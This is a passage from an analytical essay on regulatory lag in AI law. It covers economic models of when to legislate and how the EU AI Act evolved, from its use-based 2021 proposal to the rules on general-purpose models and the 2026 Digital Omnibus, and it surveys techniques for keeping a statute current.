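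That result depends on having a bill ready that works as soon as it passes. If the parliament has to start from nothing, slowness delays protection whether it begins now or later, so starting early gains less. The result also depends on the other numbers. If the probability of a real risk is 0.1 instead of 0.2, waiting is at least as good as acting for every value of *q*. So people who disagree about when to legislate may just disagree about how likely the danger is.

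How easily a parliament can undo the law matters too. Suppose it passes the bill, finds that the risk was not real, and recovers half the cost by repealing it. Acting now then costs 6 on average instead of 10, and the threshold for *q* falls to about 0.22. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* recommends that US agencies consider how easily they could revoke a rule, along with uncertainty and timing.

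### When the technology is hard to undo

The real-options argument for waiting assumes that a law is hard to reverse. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a technology that is hard to reverse and reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. Nobody knows at first whether it does, but the flaw becomes less likely the longer society goes without a disaster. If the disaster comes, sectors that have switched suffer damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of them cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest schools as an example, since schools may be unable to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

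In the simplest case, where the two technologies would be equally useful in a sector if they were of equal quality, the sector should switch when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, which is the quality of the new technology minus that of the old. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the probability that the flaw exists (*μ*), the rate at which a real disaster would arrive (*λ*) and the chance of being unable to switch back (*η*) by the loss to a sector that cannot switch back. That loss is the old technology's forgone output plus the damage (*δ*) beyond what the new technology produces. Both continue forever, growing at the rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and the model discounts them at the rate *ρ*.

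Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as the fear of a disaster fades. In the numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. The flaw exists with probability 0.2 and would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors that have switched could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

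In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly partly because damage grows along with capability. The other reason is that when future output grows almost as fast as the model discounts it, a few years' delay loses little value, while permanent damage loses an enormous amount. The weight on permanent net damage is 1/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ), which is about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. Much of the difference between 40 and 60 years thus comes from setting the growth rate so close to the discount rate.

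The result also holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, adoption should be faster when growth is faster. If every sector could switch back freely, the right side of the formula would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about their conclusions. They assume, for instance, that society learns about the danger just as quickly if nobody uses the technology, and they accept that early use could teach people how to use it safely. If regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption could become the better choice. A forty-year timetable is not realistic for AI, which hundreds of millions of people already use every week.

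The model supports delaying adoption, not legislation. Companies in it adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. The remedy is a tax or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, which the government relaxes as evidence of safety accumulates, so rules are needed from the start. The model also has no regulatory lag, since the government can set a tax or a ban at any moment.

Much of the disagreement about waiting is therefore about whether a premature law or a premature release is harder to undo. For the most capable models, the release looks harder to undo. Some bad laws have lasted for decades, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the EU postponed large parts of the AI Act within eight months of the Commission proposing the delay, whereas a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

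### Severe harm and preparation

If the harm in the worked example is 1,000 instead of 100, acting now becomes better once *q* exceeds about 0.04. With the same five-year average, *q* for a real risk reaches that level in about ten weeks, and no legislature can collect evidence and pass a major statute in that time. Some scholars treat human extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit.

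Winter and Bullock call that argument theoretically sound but doubt that it settles much. Powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could risk an infinite loss too. Restrictions in democracies might not lower the risk if authoritarian states continued the research. The first objection seems good against the claim about infinite losses but weaker against the finite version, in which a specific rule, such as a duty to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, imposes little burden and blocks few of the benefits.

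They propose avoiding strict rules for now and spending heavily on the government's ability to act later. They want developers to report on their models, employees to have protection when they disclose dangers, and officials to have the expertise to understand the information they receive. Recruiting those officials and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Using the numbers above, if preparation shortened the wait for a working law from 63 months to 23, the expected loss from waiting would fall from 13.7 to 7.7. Preparing and then waiting would be better than passing the bill now as long as the preparation added less than 2.3 to that loss.

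But preparation may itself need legislation. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report safety test results and security measures to the US Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The administration relied on existing powers under the Defense Production Act rather than a new statute, and the proposal lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

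## Did general-purpose models overtake the EU AI Act while it was being written?

In April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that regulated AI according to its use. This approach seemed durable because uses such as sorting job applications would continue even as the software changed. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no single intended use, and the proposal contained no duties for the developer of its underlying model.

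### A law about uses

The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, lists exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and checks on travel documents among the high-risk uses. Companies could still sell spam filters and video games freely. The summary also calls the Commission's definition of AI "future-proof". The Commission had attached a list of AI techniques to that definition and planned to update the list by delegated act. It expected the techniques to change but did not foresee important products with no definite use.

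A system's risk level depended on its "intended purpose", the use its provider intended for it. Suppose a company sells a tool for sorting job applications, built on another developer's language model. The tool is high-risk because it is intended for recruitment, so the company must assess and document it. The model's developer had no such purpose in mind and has no duties, although only the developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests. The Commission left the two companies to settle by contract what information they would share. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares putting such models under this law to fitting a square peg into a round hole in its subtitle.

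### The Council's texts before ChatGPT

Some people noticed the gap within months. In the public consultation of August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and other organisations warned that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Risto Uuk heads the institute's European policy work and helped to shape the provisions that followed, so he knows the history well but has a stake in how people judge it.

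The Council's first response was to exclude general-purpose AI from the law. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, proposed a new Article 52a in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). The article said general-purpose systems would not count as having an intended purpose, so selling or using one would trigger none of the Act's requirements. Examples of such systems in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) include speech recognition, translation and question answering. The recruitment tool would have stayed high-risk, but the model's developer would now have been explicitly exempt. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* pointed out the exclusion at the time. Uuk describes the Slovenian text as the earliest hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which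 is generous, since the text named the category only to exclude it.

France, which held the presidency next, reversed this in May 2022. It deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, which covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Developers of these systems would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements and help companies that built on their systems comply.

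The member states adopted a weaker version as their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) explains that the duties would apply only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the likely effects and adopted an implementing act, a measure that sets out how a law applies. Developers could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith.

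The Council began drafting rules for general-purpose AI about half a year before ChatGPT was released. But those rules would have based a developer's duties on how its system might be used, such as to sort job applications, rather than on what the model could do.

### ChatGPT and the final year

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. That is compatible with Uuk's account of early warnings, since specialists working on a law can know about a problem before most of the politicians who vote on it do.

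In its position of June 2023, Parliament proposed to regulate the model itself. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The new Article 28b, reproduced in Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation*, required providers to meet duties on risk management, data governance, cybersecurity, energy efficiency and registration before putting a foundation model on the market. These duties applied however the model was later used. Parliament wrote them into the statute, whereas the Council had wanted the Commission to work out the details later.

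France, Germany and Italy objected in November 2023. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that they wanted codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Developers would have published model cards, short documents with information about a model. According to TechInformed, the three governments argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology, and they opposed "un-tested norms".

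This repeated the principle of the 2021 proposal, which has some merit because no authority had experience of regulating models, and a model harms nobody until somebody uses it. Critics suspected that the motive was to protect two European developers the rules would have covered, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

The presidency's draft compromise of 28 November, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), would have placed duties on models, as Parliament wanted. But the presidency described these duties as "very limited", and developers could show compliance by following codes of practice. Models with systemic risk would have further duties. The draft presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It also proposed the AI Office, because supervision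 by 27 sets of national authorities did not suit a handful of models sold everywhere.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour session. The final Act's compute threshold is a tenth of the draft's. The draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the Act requires this only for models with systemic risk. Such large, late changes suggest that nobody was very sure which models each rule should cover. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

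### Schrepel and Uuk on what went wrong

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks this history discredits the Act's design. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, he writes that the risk-based approach "collapsed" once language models cut across the sectors on which the obligations depended, and that policymakers then had to add a second layer based on capabilities. He does not think broader drafting would have helped, because machine learning develops unpredictably. A definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027, so he considers a future-proof AI Act an illusion. He would prefer a law that is revised once incidents or small companies' compliance costs pass a set level, with authorities monitoring its effects continuously.

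Uuk draws the opposite lesson from the same amendments, arguing that the procedure worked as it should. Legislators found a gap in the proposal, filled it before the law took effect and created an office to supervise the new rules. They also left much of the detail to a Code of Practice that can change without a new statute. He accepts, however, that only enforcement will show whether the result is good enough.

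"Collapsed" seems too strong. Most of the Act's substantive provisions still concern high-risk uses, and the rules for models supplement them. A recruitment tool needs much the same checks whether it runs on a language model or on something older. But Schrepel is right about future-proofing. The drafters had made the list of techniques easy to update, but the part that became outdated was the assumption that every important system has an intended purpose. A delegated act could not have changed that assumption, because it was an essential part of the law. Tekla Emborg, writing on Verfassungsblog days after the deal, treated the missing definition of general-purpose AI as a clear example of the pacing problem.

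Uuk's account leaves out how much depended on timing. If the AI Act had moved as fast as the Digital Services Act, it would have entered into force in March 2023, and its text would probably have been final before ChatGPT appeared. At best, it would have contained something like the French rules of May 2022. The EU could adapt the Act in 2023 because the text was still unfinished. This is evidence against the view that faster lawmaking cures regulatory lag, since a faster legislature would have needed to amend its new law almost at once.

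### What uses alone would have missed

If the April 2021 text had passed unchanged, it would still have covered the recruitment tool, the exam scorer and the surgical robot, but it would have missed harm that involves none of the listed uses. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon is not using a high-risk product, and the provider never intended that purpose. The provider would have had to do little more than tell people they were talking to a machine.

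The original proposal would also have assigned the work of checking models inefficiently. A flaw in a model may carry over to thousands of products, but each company with a high-risk product would have had to look for it separately, without a statutory right to the developer's documentation.

The final Act deals with both problems, but in loose terms. For example, a GPAI model must show "significant generality". Gstrein and colleagues call the definitions rather general, and suspect that this flexibility made them acceptable to legislators. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* predicts objections and perhaps cases before the EU's Court of Justice, because companies could read the definition to include many different technologies. The Act measures "high-impact capabilities", its criterion for systemic risk, against the most advanced models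 of the day, so the threshold developers face changes as those models improve.

The information that developers must pass on is also too general to reflect the risks of what a particular customer builds, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. The recruitment company can learn how the developer tested the model, but it still has to check for itself whether the model ranks applicants fairly.

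AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have since raised a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, while the additional duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's provider. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, also finds that agents don't fit neatly into either category, and that much of the risk now depends on how companies deploy them. It adds that the Act barely considers the online platforms that host large numbers of models. The gap is smaller than in 2021 because the developers of the underlying models now have duties, but a company that gives an agent access to its email and bank account may have few duties under the Act.

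### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the Commission proposed to amend it, mainly because of the lack of harmonised standards. Without a standard to follow, a company has to work out for itself what the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight mean for its product, and then defend its answer. As Marcelin explains, the standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline that had already been extended from April. The rules for high-risk uses were to apply on 2 August 2026.

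Governments were late as well. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) mentions delays in naming national authorities and product certification bodies, and missing guidance, some of which the Commission itself was supposed to write. Because legislators had kept technical detail out of the statute, it depended on documents that others had to finish on time.

Companies and politicians had also been pressing for lighter rules. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and author of a report on Europe's competitiveness, called for a pause. The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence in autumn 2025 and held many private meetings with interested parties that year. It estimated that the amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million. Late standards do not explain all the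 amendments, which also eased two burdens companies had complained about, the cost of training staff and overlapping rules for machinery.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Duty applies from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
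| National test environments ("sandboxes") | Governments must have one by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Staff's knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law applies, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements |
| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
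| AI Office's supervision of systems built on GPAI models | Covers cases where one company made both | Also covers companies in the same group; the Commission gains powers over AI in the largest platforms and search engines |

Postponing the high-risk requirements also increases the number of products exempt from them. Under the recitals (the legislators' explanatory notes), reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays the same. The amendment rolled back almost nothing already in force, but it weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which had applied since February 2025. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore slightly wrong to state that the amendment rolled back nothing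 already in force.

The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version would have adjusted to further delay, but it would also have let slow standards bodies hold up the law. With fixed dates, companies know when to be ready. However, the standards bodies had published one standard by October 2026, and legislators will face the same choice again if the others are still missing in late 2027.

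### Did the law adapt or retreat?

The Omnibus took only eight months, largely because of a deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from a larger package so that it would take effect before 2 August 2026, which it did with six days to spare. The package's data protection proposals were still under negotiation. The Commission also did without a full impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical.

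Parliament's two lead negotiators described the result differently. In Parliament's press release on the final vote, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, announced that they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed that they had preserved the Act's architecture. Both descriptions are accurate, since the high-risk rules remain in the statute but nobody has to follow them yet. Schrepel had already argued that a pause which merely delays rigid rules solves nothing. The postponement fails by that standard because it came with no new system for monitoring the Act's effects.

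Legislators postponed the high-risk rules because standards and authorities were late, not because AI had changed, so the delay is also weak evidence of whether EU law can keep up with technology. The ban on sexual deepfakes is better evidence. It was absent from the Commission's proposal, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links it to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Parliament included the ban in its position of March 2026, and it has applied since 2 December.

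The ban also avoids the weakness of the 2021 proposal. It covers systems that providers intend for producing such images, and any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore break the rule even if its provider never intended that use. The recitals make the state of the art the standard for safeguards, so providers' obligations will change as the technology does. A rule about uses can evidently cover general-purpose systems if it refers to foreseeable results as well as intentions.

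But hardly anybody publicly defends the images covered by the deepfake ban, and the ban requires little of most developers. The duties on general-purpose models were far more contentious. About eight months passed between Parliament's position on the deepfake ban and the day it applied. For the model duties, the same interval was nearly 26 months, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could enforce them. The EU has shown that it can quickly postpone a rule or add a popular one, but it has not yet moved nearly as fast to add one that major developers oppose.

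## How can a statute be written so that it stays current?

New rules that major developers oppose take the EU years to pass, so there is a good case for writing statutes that need fewer amendments, which lawyers call future-proofing. A drafter can choose words general enough to cover products not yet invented, let someone other than the legislature change the parts that go out of date fastest, or require officials to review the law on a fixed date. The AI Act uses almost all the known techniques, and each has a drawback.

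### Neutral definitions and outcomes

A technology-neutral rule specifies a risk or outcome without specifying a technique. The EU built this principle into its telecommunications law in 2002, so that competing networks would face the same rules. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), follows the same principle. It covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The definition doesn't mention neural networks or any other method, so unlike the 2021 proposal's list of techniques, it would cover a successor to today's methods without an amendment.

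A definition written to stay current can be too broad. *The EU AI Act*, a 2024 critique from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the Act's definition of an AI system, read strictly, might include an elevator. This does limited harm because most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for.

The 2021 proposal became outdated, however, even though its rules on uses were already neutral between techniques. The later chapter on general-purpose models is less neutral, since it singles out one kind of model and puts the strictest duties on those with the most training compute. A technology-specific rule becomes outdated when it limits a law to current methods, but this chapter widened the Act's scope to include models whose risks do not depend on any one use. It therefore probably made the Act more future-proof, although its compute threshold needs regular updating.

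Drafters can also state duties as outcomes and leave the method to the company. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. This duty would make sense for a tool built in 2021 or 2031, but the Centre for Future Generations finds it far from evident what it requires in practice. Large companies can pay lawyers to work that out, but the small companies that build many of the high-risk products are less able to bear the uncertainty.

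Outcome rules work best when a regulator can measure the outcome. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a car with AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same braking test as any other car. A general-purpose model has no equivalent test, because it has too many possible outputs, and its harms are too varied, for a regulator to specify them in advance.

### Lists that the Commission can amend

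Some rules have to be specific, and legislators can put those in an annex that the executive may change. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use by delegated act if the use falls within one of those areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if doing so does not reduce overall protection.

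Article 97 gives the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this, and either can revoke it. Before adopting an act, the Commission consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. A delegated act therefore takes months even if everybody agrees with it. At the recent pace, one or two record-setting models may appear during the objection period alone.

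The Commission's power to add to Annex III is limited more by its scope than by its speed. The Commission could add a new kind of recruitment software, because employment is already one of the areas the annex lists. A chatbot sold as a companion for teenagers probably fits none of those areas, however risky it turns out to be, and only the legislature can add an area. Only the legislature can add to the banned practices in Article 5 as well, so the ban on sexual deepfakes had to wait for the Digital Omnibus.

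Annex XIII gives the Commission more discretion by listing criteria for deciding that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. They include the model's size, the quality or size of its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of users. The annex keeps the figure of 10,000 registered business users from the Council presidency's draft as a sign of wide reach. The Commission can update the criteria by delegated act. If developers found a way to build very capable models with little compute, the Commission could still designate them, but it would have to assess each model individually.

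Amendable rules can become lighter as well as stricter. The Omnibus added a power in Article 2 for the Commission to limit some requirements for high-risk AI in products where other EU product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must use this power by 2 August 2027. It may not reduce the overall level of protection, but it judges what counts as equivalent.

### Codes and standards

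Soft law means guidelines, codes, private standards and other measures that authorities cannot enforce directly. Its main advantage is that the people who wrote it can revise it. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant recalls discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology when he wrote.

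Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and checked them against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they did what they promised. The more effective programmes had legitimacy and a credible indirect means of enforcement. Stem cell research has both, since the leading journals publish only scientists who follow the agreed standards. Marchant concedes that AI is harder, because some guidelines would reduce companies' profits.

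The AI Act tries to enforce soft law indirectly by tying it to binding duties. Article 56 requires the AI Office to help independent experts, companies and others write codes of practice for general-purpose models, and to encourage revision of those codes. Nearly a thousand participants contributed to the Code of Practice, according to Uuk. The drafters published it on 10 July 2025, about nine months after they began and ten weeks after the statute's target date. A provider that doesn't sign it still has the statutory duties and must show compliance another way.

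As Uuk argues, the Code can update what the AI Office expects of developers without reopening the law. But Article 56 sets no deadline for revising it, and a revision as thorough as the first drafting would take most of a year, longer than it took to amend the statute through the Omnibus. The Code's speed advantage is in smaller changes, which need no vote in Parliament or the Council.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, changed this mechanism. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU. The new version removes that option and makes the Commission alone responsible for assessing whether a code is adequate, although it must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. An updated code should be quicker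 to approve because fewer bodies have to agree, but the Commission can no longer extend a good code to companies that refuse to sign it. It can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

Harmonised standards do similar work for high-risk systems, and there the cost has been the delay that led to the Omnibus.

### Reviews, expiry dates and triggers

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act regularly. Every year it must assess whether the high-risk uses and the banned practices need changes. Every four years it must do the same for the area headings, the transparency duties and the supervision system. The AI Office must develop a method for evaluating risk levels. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", taking new technology into account.

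A review takes little effort, but it can also achieve little, because a report does not change the law. The ban on sexual deepfakes also needed political pressure. In the recitals, the European Union mentions the yearly review of Article 5 just before it explains why the ban was needed. But the ban came from Parliament after the Grok scandal, so the review clause gave legislators a convenient justification but was not the source of the pressure.

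A sunset clause is stronger, because the law expires unless legislators vote to renew it. The law's supporters then have to show that it still makes sense. The regulation on COVID certificates had a sunset clause. For frontier AI, the risk is that a deadlocked legislature lets a useful protection lapse, or that a developer who dislikes a duty waits for it to end. The AI Act has no sunset clause for its duties. The closest thing to one is the five-year limit on delegated powers, but those powers renew by default.

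In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Penn State law professor Martin Skladany proposes that legislators write future changes into the statute itself. They could use triggers that switch a rule on when a specified event occurs, and sliding scales that make a rule stricter as models become more powerful. One of his examples is a ban on training models with material about human psychological weaknesses, which would begin once models reached a set benchmark. Legislators could pass such laws now, although few of the rules would apply immediately, and developers would know in advance what was coming.

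This would eliminate the drafting and negotiating stages of lag, but only for developments that legislators had foreseen and could tie to a measure that stays useful. FrontierMath Tier 4 was useful for little more than a year. A trigger tied to a single test could fire early, or the test's owner might retire the test before the trigger fires. A trigger based on observed harm, such as a number of serious incidents, would stay meaningful for longer, but it would fire too late to prevent the worst harms.

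### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a company develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision before selling it. Under Article 57, the company and the authority agree on a plan with a time limit and safeguards, and testing may take place in real conditions. The company gets advice on the rules, and the authority sees new products early, which shortens the noticing stage. The authority must also report each year on what it has learned.

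The final Act uses the word "future-proof" only in a recital about sandboxes. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) counts sandboxes, codes of practice and real-world testing as instruments of "regulatory learning" and ranks the Act as potentially among the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws.

Sandboxes are meant to help regulators learn how the law should change, but this benefit is still only potential. Governments now have until 2 August 2027 to open them, three years after the law entered into force. Sandboxes also take up authorities' staff time, and an authority that sees its job as getting products to market may learn little about their dangers.

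Sandboxes are also of limited use for frontier AI because they give priority to small and medium-sized companies and test AI systems more than the underlying models. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox for systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. That could bring in the largest developers, but they are not required to take part.

### Rules that make companies manage their own risks

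A management-based rule requires each company to write a plan for controlling its risks, follow it and keep it up to date, so the regulator does not need to know the right precaution for every product. Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, compare this kind of rule to a leash, because it gives companies room to explore but works only while somebody supervises them. They contrast it with a guardrail, a fixed rule that keeps every company on a course the regulator has chosen, and argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for anyone to set that course in advance. For example, if a regulator forbids a lending model from using race as a variable, the model may still discriminate through postcodes.

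The company describes what its system does and what could go wrong. It adopts precautions, checks whether they work and corrects them, documenting each step so that a regulator or outside auditor can inspect the process. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not reliably identify her. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

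Regulators have used this approach where factories differ too much for uniform rules. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which toxic air pollution fell in US states that required companies to plan for preventing it, and in which foodborne illness declined after food producers had to write safety plans. These results may not transfer fully to frontier AI. Officials can find out which food safety plans fail by counting cases of food poisoning. But a plan to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon may look equally good on paper whether or not it would work, and learning from failures could be disastrous.

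Plans can also become mere paperwork, so regulators have to require updates and check them. Some fixed rules remain useful too. For instance, Coglianese and Crum would accept a specific duty for chatbots to direct users to a crisis line if they ask about self-harm, alongside the general duty to look for new risks.

The AI Act contains management-based rules for high-risk systems and for models. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a "continuous iterative process" of finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice requires each signatory to write a safety and security framework.

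### One duty from the statute to the company

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it does not specify who inside the company should do this. Commitment 8 of the Code does, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring those who manage them, and giving independent assurance that the arrangements work. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture. Under Measure 1.1, the company describes in its framework how it has allocated the four responsibilities.

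| Layer | What it contains | Who can change it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Years; eight months for the Omnibus |
| Annex XIII | Criteria for which models the duty covers | Commission, by delegated act | Several months |
| Commitment 8 of the Code | Four responsibilities, resources and risk culture | AI Office with experts and companies | Months |
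| Company's framework | Who holds each responsibility | The company | Weeks |

Suppose a developer starts selling agents that can run for days without supervision. Within weeks, the developer can appoint someone to manage the new risks. The Code needs changing only if the four-way division stops making sense, and Article 55 may never need changing. Future-proofing should work this way, with the most general text at the top and the text that will go out of date soonest at the bottom.

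One weakness of this arrangement is that the layer that changes fastest is the regulated company's own framework, which the company can weaken as quickly as it can improve. The Code limits this by making signatories explain their changes to the AI Office and reassess the framework at least once a year, but someone at the AI Office still has to read the new version and object. A second weakness is that general wording leaves companies unsure what to do. The Commission published its report on Commitment 8 in October 2026, more than fifteen months after the Code. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, because clarification was most needed there, and includes a legal analysis and a detailed checklist for that one measure out of many.

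The lower layers also cannot go beyond the statute's scope. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If internal deployment became the greatest danger, a revised Code could contain further commitments for its signatories, but probably only the legislature could impose a clear duty on everyone.

### Guardrails, leashes and the rigidity trap

Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, examine the Act's mechanisms as a whole and conclude that they will not keep it current. They praise the Act's neutral definitions, its reach beyond Europe and its links with data protection law. Their main criticism is that it sorts systems into fixed risk classes while the systems keep changing. As a result, they argue, the Act misses systems that become high-risk after release, fixed thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them,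 and authorities react to problems instead of anticipating them. They expect the Act to need continuous amendment and cite Italy's own AI law as a sign that member states have started to fill the gaps in conflicting ways.

The first failure is real but limited, because the Act covers a change of purpose. If a company uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, Article 25 can make that company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties this involves. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Act is weaker when a system becomes more capable but keeps the same purpose, or when staff gradually start using it for something new and nobody records the change. Continuous amendment counts against the Act only if one expects a statute to last without it, and Schrepel would regard regular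 revision as the goal.

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A question of style?*, which compares the EU with the United States. They find that the EU tries to anticipate risks and imposes comprehensive rules, which makes adaptive regulation difficult. The US federal approach is piecemeal and largely voluntary, but the states have passed many binding laws on specific problems. Harcourt and colleagues consider the US approach more stringent in practice because its rules are easier to enforce. It also lets states copy what has worked elsewhere, a process known as laboratory federalism.

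University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises the contrast as European guardrails against American leashes that governments can pull when they need to. It describes the AI Act as a "rigidity trap", meaning that its rules took so much political effort to agree that they are hard to adjust but not hard to remove. Philipp Trein, one of the three, argues that adjusting the Act in response to evidence has already proved harder than repealing parts of it. (The press release also states that a new law has replaced the Act, but the Omnibus only amended it.)

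Harcourt and colleagues use "leash" differently from Coglianese and Crum, who count Article 9 of the AI Act as a leash because it makes companies manage risk continuously. Harcourt and colleagues look at when governments intervene and how easily they can enforce the result, while Coglianese and Crum look at what a rule asks of a company. Both can be right, since a statute that is hard to amend can contain a flexible duty. A different Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also finds the Act procedural, incremental and open-ended, which fits poorly with describing it as a rigid wall.

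The Omnibus partly supports the idea of a rigidity trap, since it mostly postponed or lightened duties. But it also added the deepfake ban, so the trap seems to apply mainly to new duties that would be expensive for influential companies. The veto of California's first frontier AI bill suggests that American governments also have difficulty imposing such duties.

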